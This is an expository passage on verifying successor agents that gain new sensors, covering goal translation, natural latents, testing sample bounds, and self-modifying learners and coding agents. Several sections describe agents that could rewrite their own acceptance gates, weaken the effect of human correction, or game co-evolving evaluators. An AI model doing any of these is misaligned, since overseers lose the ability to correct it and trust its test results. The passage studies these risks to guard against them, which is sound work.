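De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal automatically. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The method looks for a mapping φ from new cells to old ones and a second mapping back. (Here φ is a mapping, not a sentence.) Both mappings can be probabilistic. A good pair lets each model simulate the other. If the agent translates its position into the other model, predicts a move there and translates the result back, the answer should match the original model's prediction. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability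 distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair with the smallest total. His best result after ten runs gave this mapping:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent finds the utility of a new cell by multiplying each number in that cell's column by the utility of the corresponding old cell and adding the results. The original goal gives old cell 4 a utility of 1 and the others 0. The translated goal therefore gives new cell 5 a utility of 1 and the others 0, so the agent should still stand at the right end.

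This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the ends of the corridor. Suppose the goal had been to stand in old cell 3. New cell 4 would then have a utility of 1, and new cell 3, the middle cell, a utility of 0.496. The mapping doesn't determine whether standing in the middle cell half achieves the goal or has an even chance of achieving it. An all-or-nothing goal like G can't express a utility between 0 and 1.

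The simulation is also inexact in the middle of the corridor. A move right from new cell 2 leads to new cell 3, but if the agent predicts the move through the old model, it gives new cell 3 a probability of only 28% and new cell 4 about 72%.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. His search also found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves, so different runs can translate a goal differently. More importantly for a successor with a new sensor, the method requires both models to have the same possible readings and actions, and he leaves replaced sensors to later work. One could compare the models on the old readings alone, but that would give no basis for assigning different utilities to two states that differ only in what the new sensor shows.

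### When translation is guaranteed

A more recent result does allow the successor to have extra sensors. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may disagree about everything else. Each agent explains the link between the observables with its own hidden variable, called a latent. Once the agent knows the value of its latent, X₁ gives it no further information about X₂.

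Suppose X₁ and X₂ are dipstick readings from opposite ends of the tank, and the parent's latent is the water level. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the parent's latent is sure to be a function of the successor's, whatever latent the successor uses, exactly when each observable alone determines the parent's latent. They call such a latent natural. The argument is short in the exact case:

1. Suppose each dipstick alone determines the level. Given the successor's latent, the two readings are independent, so the levels calculated from them are independent too. But the two levels are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. The successor's latent therefore fixes the level.
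2. Conversely, the successor might use X₁ itself as its latent, or X₂ itself. The parent's latent can be a function of both only if each observable alone determines it.

The theorem also has an approximate version, which matters because real dipsticks are never exact. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The majority side is nearly always the same in both batches. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with one bit for a fair toss.

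The first half of G, "the tank is full", is natural because it depends on the water level, which either dipstick shows. The second half, "the building is dry", is not natural if the observables are the floors of two rooms, because a dry floor in one room doesn't settle whether the other is dry. A natural latent doesn't always exist, and even when it does, the theorem doesn't show where it is in the successor's model. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents must still work out which words refer to which latents.

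### What each answer costs

If the parent allows the successor to translate G, it must approve a method of translation before it knows what the successor will discover. An untrusted suggester could then choose whichever translation suits its proposal. *Embedded Agency* describes a similar difficulty for a capable agent trying to help a toddler, since the right questions can make the toddler seem to want almost anything. A cautious verifier could demand a proof for every reasonable translation of G, but if one of them is "no water outside the pipe and the tank", the valve will never open.

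Alternatively, the parent can restrict the successor to readings that T can express. The lemma then needs no new mapping, but the successor keeps its parent's blind spots. Suppose a new chemical sensor detects lead in the water, and T has no term for lead. The successor ignores the reading and, as its parent would have done, fills the tank, which satisfies G.

The successor could instead return to its fallback policy whenever it gets a reading that T can't express. Suppose this happens with probability u in the coin bet, regardless of how the coin landed, and the camera is otherwise 90% accurate. The successor then averages 33 − 13u dollars. If T can't express more than about 23% of the readings, the parent would do better to bet without a camera. If the sensor detects only a new kind of thing, T can't express any of its readings, so the successor never leaves its fallback.

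The fallback may not be safe either, because the parent proved it harmless only in the old language. The controller's fallback is to keep the valves shut, which leaves water standing in the pipe. Standing water is harmless according to T, but a sensor that detects bacteria might show otherwise.

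## Can testing replace proof when a successor gains new inputs?

A parent that can't prove what a new sensor's readings mean could still test the successor on a sample of nights, count the failures and keep it if there are few enough. Testing avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it gives the parent a weaker guarantee than a proof would, because it only limits how far the successor's true failure rate is likely to be from the measured one.

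### How many tests are enough?

Let h be a decision rule, such as "open the valve when the gauge reads low". The bound uses these quantities:

- R(h) is the rule's true failure rate, the probability that it fails on a random night of the kind it will face.
- R̂(h) is the fraction of failures on n test nights, which are independent random draws of that same kind.
- |H| is the number of rules in H, the set from which the successor's rule could come.
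- δ is the risk the parent accepts that the sample is misleading.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in H satisfies

|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ √((ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that one rule's measured rate is off by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). Adding up this probability over all the rules gives at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

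If the parent tests one finished successor on fresh nights, |H| is 1, and the parent needs 738 nights to be 95% confident that the measured rate is within five percentage points of the true one. This doesn't depend on the number of sensors, so testing a successor with a thousand-pixel camera also takes 738 nights. But the work of checking every response by proof doubles with each added binary sensor.

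Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. After n nights without a flood, the parent can be 95% confident only that the flood rate is below about 3/n. To show that the successor floods the building less than once in 10,000 nights, the parent would need about 30,000 nights without a flood, or 82 years. It could test many copies at once or simulate the nights, but a simulation may miss conditions that would burst a real pipe.

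### What new sensors do to the sample size

The size of H matters when the same nights are also used to choose the rule, for instance when a learning algorithm tries many rules and keeps the one with the fewest failures. The more rules it tries, the more likely it is that a bad one does well by luck.

Suppose the tank controller has two float switches, which distinguish four situations. The controller can open the valve or leave it shut in each situation, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Adding k binary sensors multiplies the number of situations by 2ᵏ, and each new situation doubles the number of rules. The last column gives the number of nights needed for the same assurance as before, five percentage points at 95% confidence.

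| New sensors | Situations | Possible rules | Nights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 1,293 |
| 1 | 8 | 256 | 1,847 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 2,956 |
| 3 | 32 | About 4.3 billion | 5,174 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 568,564 |

The parent can slow this growth by restricting the rules. For example, it could allow the successor to use only rules of the form "open the valve if these inputs have these readings". With ten new sensors there are 12 inputs, and a rule can require each one to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it. That leaves 3¹² = 531,441 rules, for which 3,375 nights are enough. However, the restriction may exclude the best rule.

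Testing even a large sample gives assurance only about the successor's average behavior. With ten new sensors, 738 nights can cover at most 738 of the 4,096 situations, so at least 82% go untested. The successor could flood the building in all of those, and the test would only put an upper bound on how often they come up.

### Tests recorded before the sensor existed

A parent with years of old records may want to use them instead of waiting for new nights. Suppose an earlier controller opened the valve every night. The pressure was high on half of those nights, and a joint burst each time it was. The records include the water level and the bursts but not the pressure, because there was no gauge.

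The parent has two candidate successors. One opens the valve only when the gauge reads low. The other is wired in reverse and opens it only when the gauge reads high. With an accurate gauge, the first never floods the building and the second floods it on half of all nights.

To replay the records, the parent has to make up the missing readings. If it picks them at random, each candidate opens the valve on half the nights, and the pressure is high on half of those, so both get a flood rate of 25%. If it enters "low" for every night, the correct candidate opens the valve every night and gets a flood rate of 50%. The reversed candidate never opens it and gets a flood rate of zero, so the parent would choose the dangerous successor.

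More old records wouldn't help, because the bound requires test nights like those the successor will face, and the old records contain no information about how the gauge's readings relate to the pressure. Statisticians can sometimes correct for a mismatch by importance weighting, which weights each old case by its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. Here the old probability of any gauge reading is zero, so the weight is undefined.

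A better method is to install the gauge first, leave the old controller in charge and record the readings for a while. The parent learns how the readings relate to the pressure, but it still sees only the results of the old controller's actions. If that controller never opened the valve when the tank was half full, the records don't show what would have happened if it had. To find out, the parent has to let the successor act, so the early trials carry the risk that the test was meant to measure.

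### A theorem about learners that rewrite themselves

These calculations assume that the successor's rule stays fixed after the test. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, examine what happens to such bounds when a learner can also change how it learns. Their agent makes a change only when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility. But that utility may be its score on a finite set of data, so the proof does not guarantee better performance on new cases.

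They measure the capacity of a set of rules by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a rule for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For the set of all rules on 32 situations it is 32, and it can be finite even when there are infinitely many rules. If the VC dimension is at most K, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the set satisfies

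|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ c₁√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The paper doesn't specify the constant c₁, so the formula shows how the error grows with K but doesn't give a sample size.

Their main theorem concerns the set of all rules that the agent could reach through any sequence of permitted rewrites. The agent keeps a distribution-free guarantee, meaning one that holds whatever distribution the cases come from, if and only if this set has a finite VC dimension. The bound then covers every reachable rule at once. When the VC dimension is infinite, a standard result shows that no sample size is large enough for every distribution.

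The 2025 version set a common limit on each reachable set separately. That isn't enough, because an agent that can move between infinitely many sets may have a pool of infinite VC dimension, even if each set has only one rule and therefore a dimension of zero. The revised version, which Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) published as *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, puts the limit on the pool.

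The theorem assumes that all cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent changes only one part of itself at a time. It also ignores computing time. Because it assumes a fixed set of possible inputs, it doesn't cover a successor with a new sensor. A parent could avoid this problem by counting the readings of all future sensors as inputs from the start and having the early generations ignore them. With k added binary sensors, the pool stays finite, although its VC dimension could reach 4 × 2ᵏ for the tank controller. If successors can keep adding sensors forever and use them in any way, the VC dimension has no finite limit and the guarantee no longer holds.

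Wang and colleagues also propose an acceptance test with two gates. Let ε be a limit on the difference between measured and true error, and let τ be a margin that the designers choose. The agent may adopt a new rule only if

- its error on a separate validation sample is at least 2ε + τ below the old rule's, and
- its whole set of rules lies inside a family whose VC dimension is at most K, which the designers fixed before looking at the validation sample.

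The true error then falls by at least τ with every accepted rewrite:

R(new) ≤ R̂(new) + ε ≤ R̂(old) − ε − τ ≤ R(old) − τ

The agent can use the same validation sample for many rewrites because ε applies to the whole family at once. But if ε is five percentage points and τ is one, a rewrite has to reduce the measured error by 11 points, so once the agent's measured error is below 11%, no further rewrite can pass. The gates also control only the average loss, so a rewrite that fills the tank more often can pass even if it causes a few more floods, unless the loss function counts floods heavily.

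The guarantee fails if the agent can rewrite the gates. The gates therefore need protection, and so does whatever protects them. Wang and colleagues state that they don't fully solve this regress.

One proof shows that some agents will destroy their own guarantee. It assumes that the agent can always find a rewrite that adds capacity without fitting the data worse, and that the agent's utility includes a bonus for capacity. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that bonus, which a real agent might not have. But an agent without the bonus can still destroy its guarantee if nothing limits the capacity it adds.

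In one of the 2025 version's numerical experiments, an agent with both gates accepted a few early changes and then stopped, while agents without the gates kept changing their set of rules and did worse on new data. The revised version has no experiments and relies on the proofs. It includes the caveat that modern neural networks often do far better than worst-case bounds predict, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still perform well.

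### Can the successor still learn from correction?

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) build a broader thesis on this theorem in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They argue that good behaviour today is not enough, because a self-modifying agent may change itself so that later correction has little effect. They call an agent teachable if, after any permitted series of rewrites, it can still take in new information from people and apply it generally.

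Suppose an inspector discovers that the successor's gauge is wired backwards and shows the successor the right response on ten nights. A teachable successor would learn to reverse its reading of the gauge, while an unteachable one might memorise those ten nights and misread the gauge on all the others.

The theorem supports only part of this. It implies that if the pool of reachable rules has unlimited capacity, no fixed number of corrections can guarantee that the agent learns the general lesson. But an agent that has shrunk its set of rules to one also satisfies the theorem's condition, even though no correction can teach it anything, because learnability in the theorem means getting close to the best rule available, however bad that rule is. The paper argues, but does not prove, that agents will have an incentive to weaken the effect of human feedback, and the International Conference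 on Machine Learning lists the paper under the label *Position*.

The paper's experiment is small. Two learners train on the same synthetic classification task, and one stops when its training steps reach a total size of 2.40 while the other continues to 5.76. Their accuracy is almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The difference between test loss and training loss is 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second, but the reported margins are ±0.034 and ±0.037. Both learners then receive the same corrections. The first improves by 0.0050 on held-out correction data and the second by 0.0044, with margins much larger than the difference between the two improvements.

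Wang and colleagues describe the experiment as a toy illustration, and it is weak evidence even for that. Neither learner can enlarge its set of rules, so the experiment doesn't test the capacity theorem. The learners also gain no new inputs. The more useful contribution is probably a proposed audit, in which the parent gives the successor a fixed batch of corrections and measures how its behaviour changes on other cases. A parent could run this audit after installing a sensor, as with the reversed gauge.

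### Coding agents that test their own rewrites

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. Two of the research systems are named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replace its proofs with test results.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a coding agent made of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, but the language model never changes. The new agent enters an archive if its code runs and it can still edit software, even if it scores no higher than its parent. The system then picks another parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.

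On SWE-bench, a benchmark of tasks in existing Python software, a new agent first attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. Only agents that solve over 40% of those 60 and rank in the archive's top two attempt another 140, for a total of 200. After 80 rewrites, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

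For one agent and 200 random tasks, the bound from the start of this section gives a margin of 9.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. The gain on SWE-bench is much larger, but the bound doesn't strictly apply because each agent's design depends on how its ancestors did on the same benchmark. Tests on a different benchmark are therefore better evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, while the original solved 20.0%. That gain is too small to distinguish reliably from chance with 200 tasks.

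Some of the changes affected what the agent could see. The original editing tool displayed only whole files, and a later version could display chosen lines. This resembles a new sensor, and the system rightly tested it by running the new agent with the new tool on every task. But the tests measured only whether the agent solved the tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark doesn't capture safety, self-improvement could amplify misaligned behaviour over the generations. They ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit and found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but they caution in the notes to their published code that what the agents write "may still behave destructively".

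In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. Their system therefore scores each agent by its clade (the agent and all its descendants), using the share of attempted tests that the clade has passed. For example, if an agent passes 4 of 10 tests and its two offspring pass 9 of 20 and 14 of 20, the clade's score is 27/50, or 54%, although the agent's own is 40%. In their experiments, the clade score's correlation with long-term improvement was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The measures used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and another earlier system had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44.

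The clade's score determines which agent the system rewrites next. For the final choice, the system uses each agent's own results and picks the agent with the highest cautious estimate, which is a low percentile of its likely success rate. With the fifth percentile, an agent that passed 80 of 100 tests gets about 73% and beats one that passed 9 of 10, which gets about 64%. This is a sensible precaution when an agent has a new tool, because its ancestors were tested without it. The best agent the system found solved 56.7% of its SWE-bench tasks, more than either earlier system, and the search took less computing time.

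The Huxley-Gödel Machine includes a theorem that a system that knew the true long-term value of every clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem doesn't address safety, and the real system has only estimates of those values. The theorem also assumes that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent's performance matters, so it ignores harm during the search. Finally, it assumes that every test is repeatable, with a result that doesn't depend on earlier events. Software tests can meet this condition by restarting from a clean copy, but physical tests may not, because a building that floods in one trial is still wet in the next.

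*The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a newer system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents evolve together with the evaluators that judge them. Its developers call the work preliminary. Better evaluators might catch faults that a fixed benchmark misses, but the two-gate guarantee no longer applies, because it requires a test that the improvement process can't alter.

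None of these experiments compares how safe an agent is before and after it gains a tool, a memory or a sensor. A direct comparison would run the same agent on the same kinds of task with and without the new input, and count harmful actions instead of solved tasks. With 738 tasks in each condition, the bound would put each measured rate within five percentage points of its true value, and the difference between them within ten. That would be enough to detect a sensor that makes an agent much more dangerous, but not one that causes a disaster once in a thousand tasks.
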